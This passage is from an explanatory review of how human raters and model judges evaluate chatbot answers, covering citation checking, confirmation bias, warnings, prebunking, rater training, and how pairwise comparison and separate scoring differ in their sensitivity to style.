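Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise taking the majority vote of raters who saw its quotations. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the team collected the assisted ratings later and had invited earlier participants back.

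### Research can reinforce a wrong answer

Raters who open sources may still look mainly for confirmation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time.

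Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second wave of the experiment didn't prevent this. Half of the participants also had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Participants with the list got 73% of the test questions right and those without it got 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

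The researchers suggest that people became more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any part of the explanation. For example, someone might confirm that a legal rule exists and then trust the model's mistaken application of it.

Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because some web pages may have supported the wrong answers. Participants also moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong, so their research helped them somewhat. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing the model's answer and got 73% right. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of those participants. With so few people and such varied scores, this comparison can't show whether seeing the answer first was harmful.

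These participants spent far longer on each question than most paid raters could, and they still did no better than the model. Time and access to sources may not be enough for specialist questions. Raters could also research a question before they see the model's answer, so that the answer doesn't steer their search, but then they wouldn't know which claims they will need to check.

### What a source check can miss

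Checking the source properly doesn't help if the source is wrong. Menick and colleagues argue that a list of approved sources wouldn't solve this, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every claim of interest.

A genuine quotation can be as selective as a list of accurate claims, and raters who open only the cited page won't see the evidence the quotation leaves out. Sometimes the page itself shows that a quotation is misleading. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, an answer about Indian property law quoted a statement from a web page as fact, but the statement was part of an exam question that asked students which of several statements were correct. Raters would have to read the text around the quotation to notice this.

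Raters need a separate rule for uncited claims. They judged only 15.0% of Gemini's sentences in 2024 to have full support, mostly because the others had no citation. Rejecting every uncited sentence would be too strict, since "Happy to explain further!" needs no source. But software that decides which sentences need a citation can exempt too many. The software that Worledge and colleagues used exempted commands, which would include medical instructions such as a warning not to give adult cough medicine to children under four.

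Some true claims are hard to support with a quotation. For example, a rater checking the claim that no US president was an AI researcher probably won't find a page that states it, and would have to look up every president's occupation. If raters reject every claim they can't match to a passage, they will reject true claims more often, and training may discourage the model from making such claims.

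Raters who check each citation separately can also miss errors of reasoning. If one source names a man's mother and another names her father, an answer can cite both accurately but wrongly call her father the man's paternal grandfather. GopherCite supported each answer with a single quotation, so it could not properly present an argument that needs two sources.

### Making sure that raters check

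Raters can easily ignore an instruction to open the sources, so the interface can enforce it. For example, it could lock the "approve" button until the rater pastes in the supporting sentence and a program confirms that it appears on the cited page.

Jain and colleagues used a similar rule for the people who wrote examples to train their assistant, but not for the crowd workers who rated sentences. A program accepted an example only if every explanation cited at least one piece of evidence, the writer had used every selected quotation, and each quotation matched the search results word for word. The paper doesn't report how often the program blocked an example or whether the rule made the examples more accurate.

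A program can confirm that a sentence is on the page but not that it supports the claim. Worledge and colleagues found that citation software often cited passages that shared words with a claim but didn't support it. For a statement about why people use plain English, it cited a style guide for international standards that also mentioned being easy to understand. A hurried rater could paste the sentence from that guide and unlock the button.

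A second person can catch some of these mistakes. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), one expert graded each AI-written consulting report and another reviewed the grading. The reviewer checked that each cited source existed and supported its claim, and could confirm the grading, correct it with a written reason or send it back. This method takes a second expert's time for every report.

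Other projects checked raters' behaviour less directly. Recchia and colleagues required screen recordings, while Worledge and colleagues dropped raters who failed spot checks or clicked through too quickly. About 85% of GopherCite's raters passed a short test of whether they understood the task, but passing doesn't show that they read every quotation afterwards. None of these projects compared raters who had to prove they had checked the source with raters who didn't, so the effect of enforcement on false approvals is unknown.

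Asking raters only for a supporting sentence might encourage confirmation bias, because they would be looking for agreement. The interface could also ask for the strongest passage against the claim. Another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems, provides limited support for this idea. Those who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not clearly better. Looking for opposing evidence would require a second search for each claim, and raters would sometimes find nothing because the claim is true.

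## Warnings, prebunking and rater training

A developer can try to change how raters judge without changing the answers or the rating form. The easiest way is a *warning*, which tells raters that the answers may contain errors. *Prebunking* teaches them beforehand to recognise persuasive techniques, such as appeals to fear or authority, usually with some practice. In *calibration training*, raters score example answers, then see the correct scores and the reasons for them.

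For the chatbot answer that wrongly calls the Eiffel Tower a steel structure, a warning might be a single line above the answer, "This answer may contain errors". Prebunking might teach raters to notice that words like "majestic" are there to impress. In calibration training, raters would score the answer, learn that it contains two factual errors, and discuss how many points to deduct for each.

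A warning doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so raters may simply approve fewer answers, both correct and wrong. Their cut-off would move, but their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) would stay the same. A warning could still improve d′ if it made raters read more carefully. Prebunking gives raters a cue, which helps only if the cue is more common in wrong answers than in correct ones. Calibration training gives raters a standard, but it could also just make them stricter if its examples contain many errors.

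### A warning beside every answer

The most relevant test of a warning is in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), which showed 419 people in the United States 18 answers each from GPT-3.5, now an old model. Six were genuine, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a blatant one. In one example, the genuine answer gave a colour as white, the subtle version changed it to pale violet, and the blatant version changed it to neon green and said space agencies were keeping this secret. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

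Participants rated accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a fabrication as detected if a participant rated it 1 or 2.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating, blatant fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtle fabrications detected | 25% | 32% |
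| Blatant fabrications detected | 48% | 57% |

The undetected answers include those that people rated 3, for "unsure", so the false approval rate was lower than the table might suggest.

The warning seems to have done more than make people stricter. The rise in detection corresponds to a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations on the bell curve. People accepted about 72% of genuine answers across both groups. If the warning had made people that much stricter about everything, this share would have been roughly seven percentage points lower in the warned group than in the other. But the groups' average ratings of genuine answers hardly differed.

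It is less clear whether the same warning would help against polished errors. The blatant fabrications had a sensational tone as well as false claims, so the warning may have prompted people to notice the tone. The subtle fabrications are closer to what raters usually face, and people missed two-thirds of them even with the warning. In addition, two-thirds of all the answers were fabricated, a much higher share than most raters would see.

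General warnings can also lower belief in true statements. In a 2020 experiment by Clayton and others, a warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones (cited in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*).

Nahar and colleagues also gave participants "like" and "dislike" buttons modelled on ChatGPT's. With the warning, the share of answers they disliked rose from 27% to 31%, but the share they liked did not change significantly. Across both groups, participants liked 52% of the subtle fabrications. A warning may therefore improve ratings of accuracy without much changing which answers people like. This would matter to a developer who collects only overall preferences.

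### Warning people that a model may try to persuade them

Another warning covers persuasion as well as mistakes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that language models "can sound confident and persuasive, but their responses aren't always accurate or balanced". They also warned that a user or company can prompt a model to manipulate people or to emphasise one side of an issue.

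In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each participant's opening position, unless the participant started near the middle, in which case the researchers randomly chose which side it argued. Participants reported their attitudes before and after the conversation.

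Without a warning, attitudes moved towards the model's side by an average of 8.42 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%). When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, which weights the topics differently, the reduction was 2.06 points. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

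These results show that people resisted the model more, but not that they judged its arguments better. The political questions had no correct answers, so the experiments could not measure how well people told accurate arguments from inaccurate ones. Trust in AI fell by a statistically insignificant 0.83 points out of 100, which suggests that the warning did not make people distrust AI in general. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still discount a good argument from it. If a chatbot correctly argued that the Eiffel Tower is wrought iron, the same warning might keep a rater believing that it is steel. Orchinik and Rand leave the warning's effect on accurate persuasion to future work.

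### Five briefings on persuasive techniques

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested prebunking with true claims as well as false ones. They first used GPT-4o to label the persuasive techniques in 214,646 professionally fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%.

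The team turned this "playbook" into a briefing on 13 groups of techniques, how common each is and which tend to occur together. Participants then practised identifying the techniques in three claims and received feedback.

In the experiment, 749 US adults each received one of five briefings at random. They then rated 20 short claims about recent events for believability on a scale of 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true and 13 were false. The accuracy prompt in the table asked people to consider whether claims were accurate, and the reminder told them that using a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false.

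| Briefing | People | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
| Reminder only | 155 | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
| Accuracy prompt | 154 | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Techniques only | 140 | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| Techniques and reminder | 145 | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

The combined briefing did not produce a significant gain on average. The gap was 0.23 points wider with it than with no briefing (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58) and 0.32 points wider than with the reminder alone. The chance that a participant rated a random true claim above a random false one rose from 76% to 80%. That increase was barely significant, and only after the team removed three people who had entered the survey through a leaked link.

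The briefing did help with claims on topics that participants described as unfamiliar, widening the gap by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points for familiar topics. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004). On unfamiliar claims, the accuracy prompt widened the gap by only 0.07 points. This is encouraging for rating, because raters who already know a subject need less help.

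Belief in true claims stayed almost exactly the same in all five groups, and the data ruled out an average change larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The combined briefing appears to have worked by lowering belief in false claims. For unfamiliar true claims alone, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small change.

Some of the gain may have come from who finished and how long they spent. About 15% of participants in the two groups that learned the techniques dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so those who remained may have been more patient. The median session lasted 33 minutes with the combined briefing and 26 minutes with none, and no group read an unrelated text of the same length. The briefing could also have influenced participants' familiarity ratings, which they gave afterward.

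### Why persuasion is not proof of falsehood

The reminder separates how someone presents a claim from whether it is true. A health agency urging vaccination may appeal to authority and fear and still be right. Someone who has just learned to spot such appeals could start to treat each one as evidence of a lie. In their version of the reminder, models were also told to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and to be sceptical only of claims that were both implausible and full of persuasive techniques.

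Guo and colleagues gave the same five briefings to two model judges, which answered as simulated American adults. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true claims and the false claims for which it reported having no reliable facts.

| Briefing | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| Techniques only | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 |
| Techniques and reminder | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 |

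Teaching Gemini the techniques without the reminder lowered its belief ratings for true claims and left those for false claims unchanged. Gemini also became worse at ranking true claims above false ones, so the smaller gap between the ratings wasn't just a change in how it used the scale. Adding the reminder reversed the damage and produced the best result of the five briefings.

GPT-4o-mini did not have this problem. The techniques alone widened its gap from 0.77 to 1.61 points, and adding the reminder widened it to 2.06. The reminder seems mainly to have spread the model's ratings further apart, since it ranked true and false claims about equally well with or without the reminder. People who learned the techniques without the reminder did not lose belief in true claims either. The reminder takes raters a few seconds and may prevent a serious error, but only one model judge, now an old one,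 has been shown to need it.

In another test, model judges rated 2,000 false claims and no true ones. The combined briefing lowered GPT-4o-mini's average rating by 0.60 points. A judge that rated all claims lower, true or false, could have produced the same result, so Guo and colleagues describe this as a test of suppressed belief and not of the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### When a persuasive technique is a useful cue

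Suppose appeals to authority appear in 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. A rater who rejects every answer with such an appeal and approves the rest has a false approval rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 20%. The rater achieves a d′ of about 1.09 without knowing anything about the subject. If the appeals appear in 60% of both wrong and correct answers, the same rule gives a false approval rate of 40%, a false rejection rate of 60% and a d′ of zero.

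Guo and colleagues' collection can't show which case is closer to reality, because fact-checkers rated only 4.3% of its claims true. It shows how often dubious claims appeal to authority, but not how much less often true claims do.

The experiment's design may have made the cue unusually useful, because GPT-4o wrote every false claim while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources. Participants may partly have learned to tell a chatbot's rhetoric from a journalist's. A rater who judges one chatbot's answers sees correct and incorrect claims in the same style, often stated with equal confidence. Prebunking for raters would therefore need separate evidence that the techniques it teaches them to spot are more common in the model's mistakes than in its correct answers.

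### The dispute over inoculation games

Guo and colleagues designed their briefing partly in response to a dispute over *psychological inoculation*, an older form of prebunking modeled on vaccination. People see a weakened form of manipulation, learn how it works, and should then resist stronger forms. Two well-known examples are the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which expose players to common techniques for producing misinformation.

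Early evaluations compared average ratings of news items before and after people played a prebunking game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham objected that such averages mix the ability to tell true items from false ones with a general tendency to call things false. They reanalysed five studies using ROC curves, which plot the share of true items that people accept against the share of false items they accept, at every cut-off for acceptance. Unlike d′, this method doesn't assume that impressions of true and false items vary equally.

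When the true and false items were comparable, the games led players to rate all news as less believable but did not make them better at telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could be harmful because someone who rejects sound evidence about a vaccine may be worse off than someone who believes a silly rumour.

In one of the five studies, participants rated three true tweets as well as the false ones, but the published report left the true tweets out. The game *Bad News* therefore appeared to help people spot falsehoods, and readers could not see how it affected belief in true tweets. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes new experiments that included more true tweets. In these, too, the game made people more sceptical, but it had little or no effect on how well they told true tweets from false ones. It remains unclear whether players found the tweets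 less credible or only used the rating scale more harshly.

Defenders of inoculation replied with much more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or more credulous overall.

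This analysis directly answers the critique because it separates the same two quantities in a far larger sample. Its main weakness, which the psychologist Tom Stafford discusses in the newsletter essay *Helping people spot misinformation*, is that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation, so they may share a flaw that pooling would not remove. For example, their false items might be more obviously manipulative than real misinformation. Stafford still finds the analysis fairly persuasive, but notes that Hoes and others, who collected their own data in 2024, found more scepticism and no better discrimination.

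*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an experiment in which participants whose inoculation focused on accuracy became slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action. They did no better on false statements that supported climate action, or on true statements of either kind. The training did not make them doubt everything.

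One way to reconcile these findings is that inoculation helps people tell true items from false ones when only the false items use the techniques they have learned about, but otherwise mostly makes them more suspicious. Nobody has tested this explanation on chatbot answers.

### What employers learned about training raters

Industrial psychologists were trying to make supervisors rate employees more accurately long before chatbots existed. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) sorts the training methods into four kinds. *Performance dimension training* familiarises raters with the scales, and *behavioural observation training* teaches them to observe and record what people do. *Rater error training* describes common mistakes, such as the halo effect and excessive leniency, and tells raters to avoid them. *Frame-of-reference training* gives raters a shared standard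 for good, average and poor performance, so it is a form of calibration training.

Rater error training is the closest equivalent to warning raters not to let polish influence them. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) tested it against accuracy training on 108 people, who rated workers on videotape. Four groups received error training, accuracy training, both, or neither.

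Error training reduced the halo effect but did not make ratings more accurate. Accuracy training made them more accurate and less lenient. Raters who received both were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training, so the error training seems to have undone part of the benefit.

Teaching raters to distrust matching scores can make their ratings less accurate, because two qualities often do go together. Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 4 for both correctness and style. A rater who has learned to distrust matching scores might lower the correctness score to 3. That rating would be wrong, but it would make the two scales look more independent, so a developer who measured only the correlation between them could mistake the change for success. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) likewise discusses how error training can replace one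 habit of responding with another that lowers accuracy.

Frame-of-reference training has a better record. A typical session lasts about 45 minutes. The trainer reads out the definition of each scale and describes behaviour that would earn a high, middling or low score. Trainees then watch a practice video, rate the person in it and compare their scores. Finally, the trainer gives the correct scores and explains them. For employee ratings, a score usually counts as correct if several experts agreed on it after watching the video separately.

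In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) pooled more than four times as many studies as Woehr and Huffcutt had, and concluded that this training makes ratings more accurate. One of the largest gains was in *Borman's differential accuracy*, which measures how closely a rater's scores follow the correct scores across the people being rated. Because it is based on a correlation, a rater can't improve it by lowering every score by the same amount. The training therefore seems to help raters tell better work from worse, not just make them stricter.

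Much of the benefit of rater training may come from practice with feedback. In an experiment that separated the parts of the training, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Explaining the scoring standard made raters agree more, but did not make them more accurate than practice alone.

### Adapting calibration training to chatbot answers

If every wrong example in rater training is polished and every correct one is plain, raters can get perfect scores by distrusting polish, and they would then reject well-written correct answers in their work. A better set would also include clumsy wrong answers and polished correct ones, so that raters could succeed only by judging the claims. It should contain enough correct answers to show whether raters have merely become stricter.

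The scores attached to the examples should come from checked facts wherever possible. Expert agreement is often the best standard available for rating a supervisor's leadership, but experts who favor an answer because it is fluent could teach trainees to do the same.

Calibration training gives raters a shared standard, which will probably help most with questions such as how serious an omission is or whether an answer is clear. It will do less for factual errors unless it also teaches raters when to stop and check, because a rater may know exactly how many points to deduct for a factual error and still not recognise one. A supervisor who watches the videotape, by contrast, has already seen the behaviour and needs to learn how to score it.

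Some projects already train their raters, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer. But NVIDIA did not compare trained raters with untrained ones, so nobody knows how much the training improved the ratings.

### From a single session to paid rating

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Participants judged 18 answers in Nahar and colleagues' study and 20 claims in Guo and colleagues', while a paid rater may judge hundreds of answers over several weeks. A rater who sees the same warning every time may stop reading it. No published study seems to have followed warned raters of AI answers long enough to find out.

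The effects of prebunking could also fade. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combines 42 studies with 42,530 participants, and 35 of those studies measured the effects immediately after the training. Only 12 of the 42 reported how well people told credible information from misinformation.

Experience might make up for some of the fading. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) analysed 918 judgements of news fragments by 154 people. Early in a session, participants' average scores moved towards calling texts human-written. Loth and colleagues interpret this as learning, but participants could equally have changed their cut-off for calling a text human-written. They also cite their own larger analysis, in which people became worse at detecting fake news the longer they judged, apparently from fatigue.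 A long rating session could therefore cancel out what raters learned at the start.

Raters learn little from practice if they never find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants had been right in every earlier conversation, and others had been wrong in every one. People who were told the correct answer after each conversation later trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. People who weren't told trusted the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

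Developers often can't tell paid raters which of their verdicts were wrong, because they are asking for judgements on questions they don't have the correct answers to. They could give raters some feedback by mixing in answers they have already checked and telling raters after each of these whether their verdict was right.

The feedback would have to cover both the wrong answers raters approved and the correct answers they rejected, including those they rejected because the writing seemed too smooth. If raters hear only about the wrong answers they approved, they can avoid criticism by rejecting more answers, right or wrong.

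A developer could also use the same checked answers to test a warning or a training course. It could randomly assign raters to a warning, calibration training or neither, and track both error rates each week. Detecting a fall in the false approval rate from 40% to 35% would take about 1,500 judgements of wrong answers in each group, and more if each rater makes many of them, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

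## Comparing two answers or scoring one at a time

The developer must decide whether raters judge answers one at a time or in pairs. In *pairwise comparison*, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *absolute scoring*, they see one answer and score it, for example from 1 to 7. In a *hybrid* format, they see two answers together but score each separately.

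*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) uses the hybrid format. People saw the same tweet with a conventional and an unconventional spelling and rated both versions. Pairing the versions made it easier to separate the effect of the spelling from that of the content. This layout suits researchers who want to measure reactions to presentation, but it could work against a developer who wants raters to ignore presentation.

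### Why comparison can magnify style

Suppose a rater forms an impression of each answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and polish adds 0.3 points. To score a single answer, the rater rounds the impression to the nearest whole number. When comparing two answers, the rater picks the one with the higher unrounded impression.

| Plain answer | Polished answer | Impressions | Separate scores | Choice in a comparison |
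|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Equally correct | 5.0 and 5.3 | 5 and 5 | Polished |
| Correct | Has a small error | 5.2 and 5.3 | 5 and 5 | Polished |
| Correct | Has a serious error | 5.0 and 3.3 | 5 and 3 | Plain |

In the second pair, comparing the answers favors the one that contains an error, while scoring them separately produces a tie. The tie is safer, but the correct answer still gets no credit for being correct.

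Rounding can hide the bias in a single pair, but it doesn't remove it from the data. In 100 pairs where both answers make the same claims and impressions are spread evenly along the scale, the extra 0.3 points will lift the polished answer to the next whole number in about 30 pairs and leave about 70 ties. Polished answers will therefore score 0.3 points higher on average. If the developer turns the scores into preferences and discards the ties, all the remaining pairs will favour the polished answer.

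Comparison may also change what raters pay attention to. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people who compared options often focused on superficial features instead of evaluating each option thoroughly. They give the example of an interviewer who picks the more fluent speaker over a candidate with stronger technical skills.

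### Adding assertiveness to the rejected answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested the two formats in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, using two Llama and two Qwen models as judges. All four models are now old, and no human raters took part.

In the first experiment, the judges had to consider only whether answers followed three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, which a program could verify. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three, then made versions that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering, so the right verdict was always a tie. Judges that scored the answers separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

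The researchers then made some answers break one, two or three of the instructions and gave them an assertive tone. Judges that compared them with a fully compliant answer became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions. Accuracy hardly changed when judges scored each answer separately.

The second experiment used more realistic questions from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Each judge first chose between two answers. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the rejected answer in a different style, with instructions to keep its facts and errors. The judge then evaluated the pair again. The table shows how often the verdict flipped, averaged over the four judges.

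| Style added to the rejected answer | Compared | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness and complex language | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery and politeness | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The rejected answer was worse only in the judge's first opinion, so some flips may have corrected a mistake. A low flip rate also proves little by itself, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict. In the first experiment, separate scores did distinguish compliant answers from non-compliant ones, which partly addresses this objection. But that experiment tested compliance with formatting rules, and a judge may find a missing paragraph easier to spot than a false claim.

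A developer could exploit the bias. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on scores.

### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

Jeong and colleagues found that the better format depends on the answers being judged. They used 319 misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction, and 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often model judges matched the human verdict.

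| Judge | Misleading, scored separately | Misleading, compared | Ordinary, scored separately | Ordinary, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Judges did worse on the misleading pairs when they compared two answers than when they scored one at a time, though only slightly for GPT-4o, the strongest of these judges on that test. On ordinary pairs, every judge did better when comparing. Those pairs are labeled with human preferences, so a judge that favors the same styles people do would also do well on them.

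Separate scores probably lost some accuracy on ordinary pairs because of ties. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025), a model judge scored from 1 to 5 how closely texts matched an author's style. In one of two collections, it identified the better match only 20% of the time, mainly because most texts got the same score.

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts by judges comparing two answers, and 64 accurately described what was wrong with the answer the judge chose. They then had judges analyse each answer alone before comparing the two, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on misleading pairs from 36% to 54% but hardly changed GPT-4o's. Human raters could similarly write notes on each answer separately before comparing them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

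### Louder and wordier speech

Speech judges, models that listen to recordings and assess their quality, show a similar difference between formats. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, five of which could compare clips. They made 80 clips 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges favoured the louder clip, choosing it 58% of the time on average, with ties counted as half. When judges scored the clips separately, only one gave the louder versions significantly higher scores, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Another gave both versions identical scores but chose the louder one 59% of the time in comparisons.

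The judges also chose the wordier of two sentences with the same meaning 71% of the time, but it had no consistent advantage when the sentences were scored separately. They preferred richer wording rather than longer duration. They chose a short clip padded with silence over the unpadded clip only 41% of the time, and a clip that repeated the same words 46% of the time. Telling one judge to disregard length lowered its preference for the wordier sentence only from 70.1% to 69.5%.

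Fifteen human listeners also compared some of the clips. They chose the louder one 61% of the time, so people as well as models are biased towards loudness. They chose the wordier one 55% of the time, which could be chance. They didn't score any clips separately, so the study can't show whether people are less sensitive to loudness in that format. Huo and colleagues recommend using both formats where possible, because comparisons can reveal a bias that doesn't show up in separate scores.

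### When scores and choices disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early, small chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared pairs. The researchers converted the first group's scores into preferences and checked them against the second group's choices.

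Comparing two answers side by side and scoring them one at a time gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. The two formats favoured opposite answers in 14.2% of the pairs, and in about 45% one format gave a tie while the other gave a winner. When GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, its results differed for 58% of them.

Much of the human figure may reflect ordinary disagreement between people. Among the workers who compared pairs, one worker agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one side declares a tie. By the same measure, the two formats agreed 63% of the time. Each format's result combined three people's judgements, so the results should have agreed more often than that if the format made no difference. The format therefore probably had some effect.

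Bansal and colleagues also tried the hybrid format. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the hybrid scores implied a different preference from the separate scores. They don't say whether people or GPT-3.5 gave the hybrid scores. They suggest that judges focus on different qualities when they can see a second answer, although random variation could explain part of the difference.

The paper's abstract and one of its examples conflict on how the rating format affects attention to style. According to the abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when comparing two answers. In the example, workers who compared two answers chose the denser one, while those who scored them marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions.

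Length made no visible difference in either format. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words in the human comparisons, and longer answers didn't receive higher scores. But every answer came from the same model under a tight length limit, so there may have been too little variation for a bias to show.

The format also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the choice-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the choice-trained model gained 4.3 points and the score-trained model 5.0. A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format may therefore overestimate how much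 a model has improved.

### The case for comparison

A score depends on how the rater interprets each number. One rater's 5 may be another's 6, and a rater may become stricter over a week. In a comparison, the rater judges both answers at the same time and by the same standard, which removes most of this variation.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two shown together, or choosing the better of two. The second method combines comparison with individual scoring, because each translation still gets its own score. In the table, agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect.

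| | One at a time, errors marked | Two together, errors marked | Two together, better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Most of the gains in agreement were small. A larger benefit of seeing two translations together was that translators treated the same error more consistently when it appeared in both. Consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German.

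Comparison led to more ties here, whereas Tripathi's model judges almost never declared one. The scale probably explains the difference. Adding up penalties for many errors gives a fine-grained score, so two equally good translations seldom get the same total. Separate scoring therefore produces ties reliably only when the scale is coarse.

Seeing two translations also helped the professionals find content errors. They marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English translations. They had previously classed some of these as terminology or style errors, but a review of 50 passages found many that they had missed.

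Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the translators marked single translations in 2023 and returned to the same material in 2024 for the other two formats. Riley and colleagues found that a second look can help even without comparing translations. After translators reviewed their own or a colleague's marks on single translations, their agreement on which translations were better rose from about 53% to 57% for Chinese to English, and from 57% to 65% for English to German.

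Comparisons can also contradict one another, which scores on a single scale can't do. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests of two Llama 3 models, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 8% to 11% of cases.

### What is known about people

Some psychological experiments suggest that comparison can make people less sensitive to appearance. Hsee (1996) asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller, undamaged one, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) explains that the number of entries means more when there is another number to compare it with. In a 1999 review, Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein call this explanation the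 *evaluability hypothesis*.

*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2015) reports a similar result from a hiring experiment. Evaluators relied more on individual performance when they compared candidates, and more on group stereotypes when they judged one candidate at a time.

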